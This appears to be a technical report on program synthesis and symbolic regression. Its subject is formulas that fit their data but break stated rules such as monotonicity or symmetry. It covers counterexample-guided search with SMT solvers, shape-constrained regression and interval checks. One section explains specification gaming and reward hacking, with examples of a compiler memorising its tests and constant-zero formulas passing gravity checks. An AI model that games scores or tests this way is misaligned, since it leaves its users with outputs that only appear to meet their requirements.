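# Program Synthesis That Fits the Data but Breaks the Stated Rules

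## Why a program can fit its data and still break a stated rule

Program synthesis, as Gulwani, Polozov and Singh define it in *Program Synthesis*, is the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as a specification. The specification can be a logical formula, a score, a set of tests or a handful of examples. In Microsoft Excel's FlashFill, for instance, the user types a few entries of a spreadsheet column and the software fills in the rest. *Search-based Program Synthesis*, by Alur, Singh and colleagues, describes the underlying computation as a search for a program that agrees with all the user's examples and that the tool's own language can express.

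Symbolic regression is program synthesis in which the program is a mathematical formula and the examples are measurements. Ordinary regression fixes the shape of the formula in advance, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. Symbolic regression also searches for the shape, combining arithmetic, trigonometric functions, exponentials and logarithms into candidate equations (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*). A common search method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes new ones by altering and recombining those that score well.

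*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) divides a synthesiser into three parts: a way of taking in what the user wants, a space of possible programs, and a strategy for searching that space. The user often wants two things. One is fit, which is how well a program scores on the given data or tests. The other is that the program follows a behavioural rule, or "rule" for short, which is an explicit requirement on what the program does, usually for all inputs and not only those in the data. An example is "The predicted cost of a delivery never falls as the distance grows." If the user wants both but the search receives only the fit score, it can return a program that fits the data and breaks the rule.

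### The problem in symbols

Błądek and Krawiec (2019), in *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, put the two demands into one definition: find the function that minimises the error on the examples while satisfying every constraint. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, a system that generates programs which themselves call language models, write the same problem with a reward to maximise in place of an error to minimise. With squared error it reads:

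minimise (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all programs f in M

subject to: for every input x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

The data D consist of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and M is the set of programs that the language can express. The precondition Φ (phi) specifies the inputs to which the rule applies, and the postcondition Ψ (psi) specifies what the output must satisfy on those inputs. For the rule "no adult's predicted wage is negative", Φ(x) is "x describes an adult" and Ψ is f(x) ≥ 0, where f(x) is the predicted wage. A rule that f must never decrease compares two inputs, so x is then a pair (a, b), with precondition a < b and postcondition f(a) ≤ f(b). For a smooth formula, the same rule means that the slope is never negative in the permitted range, which is how *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) expresses it.

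The first line of the problem covers n inputs, while the second usually covers infinitely many. A low error, even an error of zero, therefore doesn't determine whether the program obeys the rule unless M is so narrow that the data single out one program. For example, if M holds only straight lines, two exact measurements are enough to determine the program. Symbolic regression is for cases where nobody wants to restrict M that far.

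### A formula with zero error that breaks its rule

Take three measurements, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the rule "never decreasing". The formula f(x) = x fits perfectly and obeys. So far as the error can tell, the formula

f(x) = x + 3x(x−1)(x−2)

is just as good, because the added product is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. In between, it rises to 1.625 at x = 0.5 and falls to 0.375 at x = 1.5. At the middle measurement, where its error is exactly zero, its slope is −2.

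If any number c replaces the 3, the formula still passes through all three points. Calculus shows that it satisfies the rule over the whole number line exactly when c lies between 0 and 1. Infinitely many formulas therefore fit the data with zero error and satisfy the rule, but infinitely many others fit equally well and break it, so the error can't distinguish between them.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) calls a program "spurious" if it matches every example but violates the specification, and defines the potential for overfitting as the number of spurious programs in the language. Suppose the language allows only whole-number values of c from −3 to 3. Seven formulas fit, of which two obey the rule (c = 0 and c = 1) and five are spurious. A fourth measurement at (0.5, 0.5) eliminates every formula except c = 0, so no spurious ones remain.

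More data help, but they ruled out every spurious program here only because the language was tiny. Once the language admits fourth powers, x + 4x(x−0.5)(x−1)(x−2) passes through all four points and has a slope of −1 at x = 1. The same construction works for five points or five thousand. Padhi and colleagues prove a general version. For any number m of examples smaller than the full set of inputs, a rich enough language admits a solvable problem on which every choice of m examples leaves at least one spurious program. They also prove that enlarging the language never reduces the number of spurious programs.

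Padhi and colleagues saw this effect in working tools when they ran five synthesisers on 180 tasks, using six increasingly rich languages. Each task was to find a condition that stays true every time a loop in a program repeats. In tools of this type, a checker answers each wrong proposal with a counterexample, an input on which the proposal fails, and the tool tries again with that input added to its examples. On one task, LoopInvGen needed 57 rounds with a language of linear inequalities and 88 with full integer arithmetic, and reached the same answer both times. In the extra rounds, it proposed spurious candidates. But across the cases where a richer language slowed LoopInvGen down, the number of rounds rose in only 27% and stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that the size of the search space was the more common reason for the slowdown.

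Held-out tests, which the user keeps from the search and applies only to its result, catch some of these failures. A held-out measurement at x = 0.5 would expose the cubic. But the formula x + 0.01·sin(1000πx) passes through the three original points and never strays more than 0.01 from the line y = x, so its mean squared error on any held-out points from that line is at most 0.0001. It still falls a thousand times between x = 0 and x = 2, because error measures how far an output is from its target, while the rule concerns whether the output rises or falls as x increases. A search is unlikely to return that particular formula, but milder versions turn up in practice. Kronberger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which genetic programming produced models with similar R² (the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for) but different behaviour.

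Held-out tests also tend to come from the same region as the data. Let the measurements be (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 4), and let the rule "never decreasing" cover all x ≥ 0. Both x(4−x) and 6x/(1+x) fit exactly, and both rise from 0 to 2. Beyond 2, x(4−x) falls, which breaks the rule, while 6x/(1+x) keeps rising towards 6. Choosing the shorter formula, the usual remedy for overfitting, selects x(4−x). Bartlett and colleagues record that researchers at a Royal Society meeting in April 2025 made the general point that mean squared error is not enough to judge a formula, because good interpolation guarantees neither sensible extrapolation nor physical plausibility. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, report from their group's earlier experiments that formulas found without shape rules were highly likely to behave unexpectedly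 even when the data contained no noise.

### Four outcomes

Fit and obedience vary independently, so a search can end in any of four ways, which Błądek and Krawiec list. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and the rule "never decreasing", each has a simple example:

| | Obeys the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the data | x | x + 3x(x−1)(x−2) |
| Does not fit | the constant 1 | 2 − x |

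In practice, a formula "fits" if its error is below some threshold, since real measurements contain noise. Noise can also make fitting the data conflict with obeying the rule. If the last measurement had been 0.9 instead of 2, no formula that never decreases could reach zero error, because the data themselves decrease. Błądek and Krawiec argue that in such cases a formula that obeys the rule but doesn't quite fit is sometimes more useful than one that fits but breaks the rule. However, a formula can easily obey the rule and still be useless as a prediction, as the constant 1 is here. Banerjee and colleagues likewise found that many programs that met their specifications earned very little reward.

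### Three causes of the same failure

A program that fits and disobeys can come about in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The data may not determine which program to choose. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, call most specifications from end users "radically ill-posed" because many programs satisfy them. In the cubic example, the dip does not improve the score, since f(x) = x scores exactly as well. Which of the two the search returns depends on the order in which it tries programs or on a preference for short formulas. More data, a better-chosen preference or the rule itself can settle the choice.

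The optimiser may exploit a gap in the score, where breaking the rule lets a program score higher than the rule-following programs the search can reach. For example, a compiler may pass its tests by memorising them. A more powerful search makes this failure more likely, and extra tests of the same kind may only give the program more to memorise. Fixing it requires changing what the score rewards or which programs are allowed.

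The system may also be unable to find a program that both fits the data and obeys the rule. The language may contain no such program, as would happen with the cubic if c had to be 2 or more, or the search may be too weak to reach one that exists. A better score or more data will not solve either problem; the system needs a richer language or a stronger search.

The three causes look alike from the outside. One way to tell them apart is to write a program by hand that follows the rule, then score it. If it ties with the program the search returned, the data don't favor either one. If it scores lower, breaking the rule improved the score, though noise in the data can cause this as easily as a badly designed score can. If the language can't express such a program, or the search keeps missing it even when the rule is enforced, the cause is a limitation of the system.

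### Specification gaming, reward hacking and overfitting

This failure overlaps with what machine learning researchers call specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The term doesn't imply an intent to cheat. In their main example, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which did what was rewarded.

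On a broad reading, every program that fits its data but breaks a stated rule is a case of specification gaming. This includes the cubic, which met the literal objective of zero error but was not the rising formula the user intended. That reading treats the score alone as the specification. If the specification also includes the user's stated rule, the cubic fails it, and the fault lies with a search that never took the rule into account.

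Reward hacking, as this report uses the term, is specification gaming by a system that a reward trains or steers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when it is possible. They consider policies, which assign actions to situations, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under two reward functions: typically a proxy that the designer optimises and the true reward that the designer cares about. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

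J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but whose reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on this proxy reward (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no two policies reverse their order this way, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

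Both inequalities are strict, so ties do not count. Suppose programs take the place of policies and fit takes the place of the proxy, and the true objective ranks every program that obeys the rule above every program that breaks it, using fit to order the programs within each group. The line f(x) = x and the cubic tie on fit, so those two programs alone do not make fit hackable. The line 1.1x also obeys the rule, but its mean squared error is about 0.017. It therefore fits worse than the cubic but ranks higher on the true objective, which makes fit a hackable proxy over any language that contains both programs. Skalse and colleagues stress that being hackable is very different from being hacked. For example, a search that has already found f(x) = x cannot improve its fit by moving to the cubic.

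They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since one reversed pair is enough, even if a search is unlikely to find it. The later *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and defines hacking as earning less true reward than that policy does. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the base policy is typical human driving. For a formula, the corresponding test would be whether it serves its user worse than the formula already in use.

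The name "reward hacking" best fits the second cause above, the gap in the score, where breaking the rule raises the score. Where the data merely leave the choice open, the failure is ordinary overfitting, in which the program explains the observations but does not generalise beyond them. In this case, however, the program fails to generalise a property. Błądek and Krawiec distinguish this qualitative generalisation from the familiar quantitative kind, which concerns the error on new data. The rapidly oscillating formula has a low error on new data but lacks the required property.

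### Hard and soft constraints

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of policies or by limiting the optimisation. Their theorems concern decision processes with finitely many states and do not carry over directly to formulas. Limiting the set of programs still works here because, when only programs that obey the stated rules remain, the true objective described above reduces to fit.

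A hard constraint excludes every program found to break the rule, however well the program fits. A soft constraint only penalises the violation, so a better fit can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the rule is that the output must never fall as x increases, and a search has found only the cubic and the line 1.1x. The score to minimise is the error plus a weight times the steepest downward slope, which gives 0 plus twice the weight for the cubic and 0.017 for the line. The line wins at a weight of 0.1, but the cubic wins at 0.001. Haider and colleagues chose a soft constraint for one of their methods because it distinguishes near misses from gross violations and so gives the search a direction. A hard constraint, for its part, excludes only the violations that the check detects. A check that compares the cubic's outputs only at x = 0, 1 and 2 would miss its violation, because the outputs rise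 from each of those points to the next.

A program search can apply a rule at five points. The first is the choice of language. Błądek and Krawiec note that polynomials built only from addition, multiplication and positive constants cannot decrease for x ≥ 0. The second is candidate generation, as in the earlier systems *AutoSR* (2026) lists that keep physical units consistent while assembling an expression. The third is selection, where Kronberger and colleagues give any formula that violates a constraint the worst possible fitness. The fourth is the reward, where a violation adds a penalty that the search weighs against error. The fifth is a final check on the finished program, which can keep a bad result out of use but cannot produce a better one.

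## Electrical and gravity formulas checked by a logic solver

Błądek and Krawiec check candidate formulas against the rules during the search and turn each failure into a test for later candidates. They tried this on three laws of physics: the gravitational force between two masses, the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel, and the combined resistance of three. Because they already knew the correct formulas, they could check whether the search had found them.

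The gravitational force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is G·m₁·m₂/r², where G is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. Two resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of r₁·r₂/(r₁+r₂). The search received 3, 5 or 10 noisy measurements and rules that an experimenter could know before knowing the formula. The force must stay the same when the masses swap places, must never be negative, and must grow with each mass. The combined resistance must not depend on the order of the resistors and must not exceed the resistance of any one of them. Two equal resistors must have a combined resistance of half that of one, and three equal resistors must have a third.

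### Why mirrored measurements are not enough

An experimenter could try to obtain symmetry by adding, for every measurement at (r₁, r₂), a copy at (r₂, r₁) with the same result. Błądek and Krawiec object that this doubles the work of scoring each formula and, more importantly, enforces symmetry only at the copied points.

The sample data in Błądek and Krawiec's conference slides illustrate the problem. Their three measurements for two resistors are at roughly (10.1, 17.4), (0.69, 4.75) and (1.43, 17.2), so the first resistor is always the smaller one. Copying gives six points. Now write S for r₁ + r₂, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the values of S in the three measurements. The formula

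r₁·r₂/(r₁+r₂) + c·(r₁−r₂)·(S−s₁)·(S−s₂)·(S−s₃)

agrees with the true law at all six points for any number c, because the added product is zero there. Almost everywhere else, swapping the resistors flips the sign of that product, so the formula is symmetric only if c = 0.

Restricting the language to symmetric formulas would work in principle, though Błądek and Krawiec consider it cumbersome. They see no easy way to restrict it to formulas in which the combined resistance never exceeds that of either resistor.

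### The search loop

Counterexample-driven symbolic regression combines genetic programming with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver checks whether any values can make a logical formula about numbers or other data true, and returns such values if it finds them.

1. The measurements go into a pool of tests, and the program generates 500 random formulas from the input variables, constants between −1 and 1, and the four arithmetic operations.
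2. The program scores every formula on the pool.
3. Each formula that passes all the counterexample tests collected so far goes to the solver. At the start there are none, so every formula qualifies.
4. The solver looks for an input on which the formula breaks a rule. If it finds one, that input joins the pool as a new test.
5. The program selects parents, alters and recombines them, and returns to step 2 with the new generation.

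A run succeeds when a formula's error is below a set threshold and the solver has shown that the formula obeys the rules. Step 3 does not use the formula's fit to the measurements, because Błądek and Krawiec wanted to avoid an arbitrary cut-off for "passing" a noisy measurement.

In step 4, the solver receives the negation of the rule. To show that Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)) holds for every x, it looks for an x that satisfies Φ but not Ψ. If it proves that no such x exists, the formula obeys the rule on all permitted inputs, including unmeasured ones. The solver reasons about the formula algebraically instead of running it on samples. For the earlier cubic, x + 3x(x−1)(x−2), and the rule "never decreasing", it looks for two numbers a < b with f(a) > f(b), such as a = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

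### One refutation

Suppose the search proposes r₁·r₂/(r₁+2·r₂) for two resistors in parallel. To test symmetry, the solver looks for positive values of r₁ and r₂ where swapping them changes the result. The formula gives 2/5 = 0.4 at (1, 2) and 2/4 = 0.5 at (2, 1), so it is not symmetric. The true law, r₁·r₂/(r₁+r₂), has no such counterexample because swapping r₁ and r₂ leaves both the product and the sum unchanged.

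The refuted formula obeys the rule that the output must not exceed either resistor's resistance. It breaks the rule for equal resistors by giving a third of their resistance instead of half.

Symmetry requires the outputs at the counterexample (1, 2) and at (2, 1) to agree but doesn't determine their value. Here both outputs are wrong, since the true resistance is about 0.667. Błądek and Krawiec therefore store (1, 2) as an "incomplete test", an input without an expected output. When a later candidate is run on this test, the solver checks whether it satisfies the rule at that input.

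An earlier version of the method could often avoid this extra work. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018) describe a program that should return the larger of two integers but returns the smaller. The solver refutes it with the input (−1, 0), for which 0 is the only correct output. This counterexample becomes an ordinary test, so the search can score later programs just by running them. Their experiments left out specifications that compare a program's outputs on different inputs, as symmetry does, because calling the solver for every program and every test would take too much computation. The 2019 method makes these solver calls despite the computation they require.

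A counterexample test, like a mirrored measurement, constrains a formula at only one input or one pair of inputs. But the test uses inputs on which a candidate failed, and if a formula passes all the collected tests, the solver still checks it over every permitted input.

### Rules as selection tests

In the basic method, a formula that is symmetric everywhere scores no better on the counterexample tests than one that is symmetric only at the collected points. Błądek and Krawiec's variant gives credit for obeying the whole rule. It uses lexicase selection, which chooses a parent by going through the tests in random order and keeping only the formulas that do best, or nearly best, on each test until one remains.

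The variant adds each rule to this list. For two resistors, the list starts with three measurements and three rules. When a rule's turn comes, the solver checks the remaining formulas against it over all permitted inputs, and those that break it drop out. A formula with mediocre fit can therefore become a parent because it obeys a rule.

A formula that breaks a rule can still become a parent if selection checks the measurements first and eliminates its rivals on them. The rules therefore act more like soft constraints during the search, although a formula must satisfy them all to count as a success. This leniency may be useful. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) reports that rejecting every rule-breaking formula severely hindered the search, because it removed formulas that could have led to better ones.

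### The experiment

Błądek and Krawiec made 15 benchmarks by pairing the three laws with different combinations of rules. They drew the inputs at random between 0.0001 and 20, then added noise to inputs and outputs, with a spread of one tenth of each variable's standard deviation. They ran each method 25 times, for up to half an hour per run, on each benchmark with each number of measurements and each of two error tolerances. The baseline was plain genetic programming, which received no rules.

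A formula fits at tolerance t if its mean squared error is below (tσ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the measured outputs. The ranges below cover the averages for 3, 5 and 10 measurements.

| Method | Fits and obeys, t = 0.1 | Obeys, whatever the fit, t = 0.1 | Fits and obeys, t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain genetic programming | 2–5% | 3–6% | 1–3% |
| Solver-guided method | 15–19% | 36–37% | 1–4% |
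| Variant with rules as selection tests | 26–29% | 68–77% | 0–6% |

At the looser tolerance, the solver-guided method found a formula that met both the error threshold and the required properties in about 17% of runs, and the variant did so in about 27%. Plain genetic programming did so in about 3%, which confirms that the measurements alone rarely lead to a formula with the required properties. About 73% of the variant's runs ended with a formula that followed the rules, but well over half of those formulas missed the error threshold.

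The advantage in both fitting the data and obeying the rules nearly disappears at the stricter tolerance, t = 0.01. Noise explains much of this. Even the true law cannot predict random errors in the outputs, so its expected squared error is at least (0.1σ)². That equals the allowance at t = 0.1 and is a hundred times the allowance at t = 0.01. A run at the stricter setting could therefore usually succeed only by fitting the noise while obeying the rules. Błądek and Krawiec observe that, with noise, each added measurement makes the task harder. The low success rates at t = 0.01 are poor evidence of how well the method recovers laws.

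Success rates also differed widely between problems. With three measurements at t = 0.1 and the rule that the combined resistance of two parallel resistors never exceeds either resistance, the variant succeeded in 96% of runs, the basic method in 72% and plain genetic programming in 12%. For three resistors with the corresponding rule, no method succeeded in any run under the same settings. Across the experiment, many of the successful formulas simplified to exactly the target laws.

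### Formulas that return zero

Gravity looked like the hardest law to recover, because the search had to build a constant near 10⁻¹⁰ from numbers between −1 and 1. The success rates were higher than expected, so Błądek and Krawiec inspected the gravity formulas counted as correct. About half returned zero for every input.

The three sample forces on their slides are about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹, 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, so a formula that always gives zero is very close to each in absolute terms. The formula is also symmetric in the two masses and never negative. The solver was therefore right to accept it, even though a law of gravity that predicts no force is useless. In the earlier four-way table, the formula counts as "fits and obeys". It is a case of specification gaming even if the specification includes every rule the user stated.

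It is unclear how the constant zero passed the fit test. The published threshold allows a mean squared error of at most 0.01σ², where σ² is the variance of the outputs, but any constant has an error of at least σ². Błądek and Krawiec do not explain the discrepancy. Either the runs used a different threshold or some numerical effect changed the result.

The zeros also make the methods harder to compare. At t = 0.1, plain genetic programming succeeded in 38 of its 1,125 runs, but 25 of those successes were on gravity benchmarks without the rule that force grows with mass, which allow zero as an answer. It may therefore have found useful formulas in even fewer than 3% of runs.

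Symmetry and non-negativity are incomplete rules because formulas unrelated to gravity also satisfy them. Proving that a formula obeys them doesn't show that it meets a requirement the user left out, in this case that force depends on mass. The rule that force strictly increases with each mass excludes every constant, and Błądek and Krawiec found no formulas equal to constant zero among the solver-guided successes on benchmarks that included it.

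Adding that rule to symmetry and non-negativity raised the variant's success rate at t = 0.1 from 16% to 36% of runs with 5 measurements, and from 12% to 40% with 10. Błądek and Krawiec suggest that extra rules leave fewer acceptable formulas but give selection more guidance. With the growth rule alone, the variant's success rates were only between 0 and 8%.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The loop of proposals and counterexamples predates its use in regression. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) built it for programmers who write a "sketch", a program with holes for the computer to fill, and a separate specification of what the program should do. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) calls the technique counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

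His simplest example is to fill the hole in x × ?? so that the result always equals x + x. If the first test input is 0, any constant works, so the synthesiser may propose 5. The checker then finds that at x = 1 the program returns 5 instead of 2. Only 2 works for both inputs, and the checker accepts it.

CEGIS depends on what Solar-Lezama calls an empirical hypothesis, that a small set of inputs is enough to determine the solution for most sketches. Solar-Lezama and colleagues needed only 511 rounds for one of the 2006 benchmarks, an error-detecting code with more than four billion possible inputs and 8,192 unknown bits. Some sketches violate the hypothesis, and in the worst case the loop has to go through every input.

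*Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Krawiec, Błądek and Swan, 2017) uses evolutionary search to propose candidate programs. The 2006 synthesiser uses a solver both to propose candidate programs and to check them, so it can prove that a sketch has no valid completion. Genetic programming, by contrast, can run out of time without establishing whether a solution exists.

Regression also differs from sketching in how much the rules determine. A sketch's specification determines the correct output for every input, so counterexamples can eventually identify the right program. In regression, rules such as symmetry leave most outputs open, and measurements have to supply the missing information. However, Solar-Lezama's tool guarantees correctness only for inputs up to a chosen bound, while the solver in the regression method covers all the real numbers that the rule permits.

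### The larger test in 2022

Three to ten measurements is very little data. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*, Błądek and Krawiec (2022) gave the search 300 training examples and compared it with standard regression methods that ignore rules. With so many examples, a handful of rules would seldom come up early in selection, so Błądek and Krawiec weighted each rule to make it more likely to be drawn.

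The configuration with this extra weight met all the rules of a benchmark in 42% of runs on average, the highest rate of any method, but its error on held-out data was significantly worse than that of plain genetic programming with lexicase selection. The program returns the formula with the lowest error on a separate validation set, and that formula may break a rule if the run has not succeeded.

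Błądek and Krawiec were surprised that random forests, which average many decision trees, and kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve, satisfied a larger share of the individual rules than the best solver-guided configurations. This happened because the conventional methods did better on symmetry and bounds, which made up 34 of the rules, while the solver-guided search did better on monotonicity and exact equalities, which made up only 12. Because the solver could not handle some of the conventional models, the comparison checked all methods on sampled inputs, which can miss violations.

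Błądek and Krawiec's test on real data, predicting the performance of 209 computer processors, is weaker evidence for their method. Several conventional methods satisfied all three rules, while the solver-guided configurations satisfied 25% to 89% of them on average. When Błądek and Krawiec replaced cycle time with clock frequency, the conventional methods' errors rose, and they concluded that those methods generalise poorly on harder problems. But the lowest conventional error, about 2,400, was still below the lowest solver-guided error, about 3,100.

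### Solver time and missing functions

Solver checks take time away from the search. In the 2018 experiments on integer and text-processing programs, a check took between 0.03 and 0.35 seconds on average, and occasionally as long as 30 seconds. At 0.35 seconds each, checking a population of 500 takes almost three minutes, about a tenth of a half-hour run. For this reason, the 2019 comparison gave every method the same time rather than the same number of generations.

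The solver's share of the running time depends on how often the search calls it. In the 2022 experiments, the basic method spent about 10% of its running time in the solver when a formula had to pass every test before verification, and about 30% when it had to pass only 75% of them. The variant that uses rules as selection tests spent about 30% with lexicase selection and about 90% with tournament selection, a simpler procedure that picks the best of a few randomly drawn formulas. Błądek and Krawiec suggest that faster, approximate checks during the search could reduce the time spent in the solver.

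A more fundamental limit is that the solvers they used do not support transcendental functions such as sines, exponentials and logarithms, so their formulas contain only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This excludes many physical laws. Even a rule about the slope at a point requires a workaround, in which they replace the derivative with the change in output over a step of 10⁻⁶. *From Affine to Polynomial* (2025), on the synthesis of program loops, notes that polynomials of high degree are also difficult for SMT solvers, although the solver Z3 found integer solutions for most of the systems in the paper's experiments.

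One way to handle functions the solver lacks is to give up its proof. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020) check rules on generated sample points, which works for any function a computer can evaluate but covers only those points. Haider and colleagues use interval bounds, which cover whole ranges of inputs. Another approach is to give the verifier more information about a function. Banerjee and colleagues, whose 2026 system also performs symbolic regression under formal rules, supply a square-root function and axioms that help the verifier reason about it.

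Recent systems often use a language model instead of genetic programming to propose candidates. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), the model proposes a condition that should hold on every pass through a program's loop, and Z3 either confirms it or returns a counterexample, which goes into the next prompt. Error messages from syntax errors are also fed back to the model. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a similar process to find certificates, mathematical functions that prove a property of a changing system, such as its safety. It can send a condition to any of four solvers or directly to Lean, a tool for checking mathematical proofs. One of the four solvers, dReal, accepts sines and exponentials but decides queries about them only up to a small numerical tolerance.

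## Regression with required shapes, such as never decreasing

Shape constraints let a user require a formula's output to stay within a range, to never fall as a particular input grows, or to curve in only one direction. For a smooth formula, these are conditions on the output, the first derivative and the second derivative. Kronberger and colleagues built such rules into genetic programming and called the result shape-constrained symbolic regression. Their check cannot express symmetry, which Błądek and Krawiec's solver can, but it handles exponentials, logarithms and sines, which the solver cannot.

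Models outside physics also need such rules. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), for instance, imposes shape constraints on prostate cancer models to correct predictions that contradict what clinicians have learned from experience.

Kronberger and colleagues used 19 known formulas from physics and engineering, each with and without a little noise, and four sets of real measurements. Two of the sets cover friction between plates, one covers the stress in hot aluminium under compression, and one covers the characteristics of almost 400 car models. For each known formula, they derived the rules from the formula and gave each search 100 training points. Specialists supplied the rules for friction and aluminium. Each evolutionary search ran 30 times on each problem.

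### How often the searches broke the rules

After each run, Kronberger and colleagues evaluated the final formula and its slopes at a million random inputs, and counted it as a violation if it broke a rule at any of them. Searches run without the rules found formulas that satisfied them in several runs only on the easiest problems, where they rediscovered the original formula. Even a small amount of noise made violations more likely.

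A formula can fit the friction data well and still break a rule. Errors here are percentages of the variance in the output, so always predicting the average scores 100%. For static friction, ITEA, an algorithm that builds sums of simple terms, had the lowest median test error without rules, at 4.46%. Friction should fall as pressure rises, but ITEA's formulas had it rising slightly. Many formulas from the unconstrained searches also went to infinity at temperatures near zero, outside the measured range. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) proposes rejecting candidates with such singularities, but this would not correct the wrong slope.

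Haider and colleagues measured how often formulas broke the rules, using 13 of the physics formulas and much more noise. At a noise level of 100%, the noise has as much variance as the output. The table gives the percentage of final formulas that broke at least one rule at one or more of 100,000 random inputs.

| Noise | No rules | No rules, constants tuned | Violators discarded | Violators discarded, constants tuned | Violation as an objective (NSGA-II) | Violation as an objective (MOEA/D) |
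|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 63.0 | 73.8 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 85.0 | 92.7 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 93.6 | 82.2 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The fourth column of percentages is not zero as it should be, even though that search also discarded formulas that broke the shape requirement, because the program rescaled formulas after checking them. A check applies only to the exact formula tested, and rescaling can change the shape. For example, multiplying a rising formula by a negative number makes it fall.

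### Interval arithmetic

To check a rule over a whole range of inputs, the program replaces each input with an interval and calculates with those. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d]. Other operations work similarly. For "never decreasing", the program differentiates the formula and computes an interval for its slope. If the lower end of that interval is zero or more, the formula never decreases over the range.

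The formula f(x) = x³ − x² + x has slope 3x² − 2x + 1. On [0, 1], 3x² lies in [0, 3] and −2x lies in [−2, 0]. Adding these ranges and the constant 1 bounds the slope by [−1, 4]. The check rejects the formula because the lower bound is negative.

The rejection is a mistake, because the slope never drops below 2/3, its value at x = 1/3. The slope could reach −1 only if x were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats each occurrence of x as a separate variable, which is also why it returns [−1, 1] for x − x.

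Splitting the range reduces the error. Two halves are not enough here, because the upper half still gives a lower bound of −0.25, but four equal parts are:

| Part of the range | Computed bounds on the slope |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.1875 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.1875 to 1.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 1.6875 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.6875 to 2.5 |

All four lower bounds are positive, which proves that the formula rises throughout [0, 1]. But the number of boxes to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four parts produces 1,024 boxes. Kronberger and colleagues did not split the inputs, but they name splitting as one way to improve their method.

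Rewriting the slope as 3(x − 1/3)² + 2/3 also works. Because x appears only once, interval arithmetic returns the exact range, [2/3, 2]. But a program that generates thousands of arbitrary formulas may not find such a form for each of them.

Haider and colleagues say that, without splitting, the check takes slightly more computation than evaluating the formula on one data point. Working out the derivatives adds to this. In the earlier experiments, the rules made genetic programming about five times slower and doubled ITEA's running time.

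### Checking at sample points

The alternative is to test the slope at a finite number of points. This never rejects a formula that satisfies the rule, but it can accept one that doesn't. Suppose a formula has the slope (x − 0.45)² − 0.001 on [0, 1], and we test it at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The slope is positive at all of them, but it is negative between about 0.42 and 0.48, where there are no test points.

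Checking random points has the same weakness. The violation above covers about 6% of the range, so five random points would miss it roughly 72% of the time. Even 100,000 random points have a 37% chance of missing a violation that covers one hundred-thousandth of the input space. The percentages in the table of violations are therefore minimums.

Haider, De França and colleagues (2022) compared the two checks in *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression*. They found that sampling, which can miss violations, gave better predictions outside the range of the data, while interval bounds, which can be overcautious, worked better when the data were very noisy.

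### Error inside and outside the data range

The rules increased test error on most problems, although Kronberger and colleagues had expected them to improve predictions, since correct rules add information. Of the 42 problems, counting noisy and noise-free versions separately, plain genetic programming had a lower test error without the rules on 27, and the version that also tuned constants did so on 32. On the aluminium data, the rules raised plain genetic programming's median error from 8.36% to 34.05%.

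They suggest several explanations, including slower convergence, a loss of variety in the population and over-cautious bounds that reject good formulas, but could not determine which was responsible. Some constrained runs on the friction data ended with a constant, which passes every "never decreasing" or "never increasing" check because it never rises or falls, much as the constant zero passed the symmetry check for gravity. The scoring does little to discourage this outcome. Formulas that violate a constraint receive an error of 100%, the same as a constant prediction, so a search that can't find a good formula that passes the check has nothing better to return than a constant.

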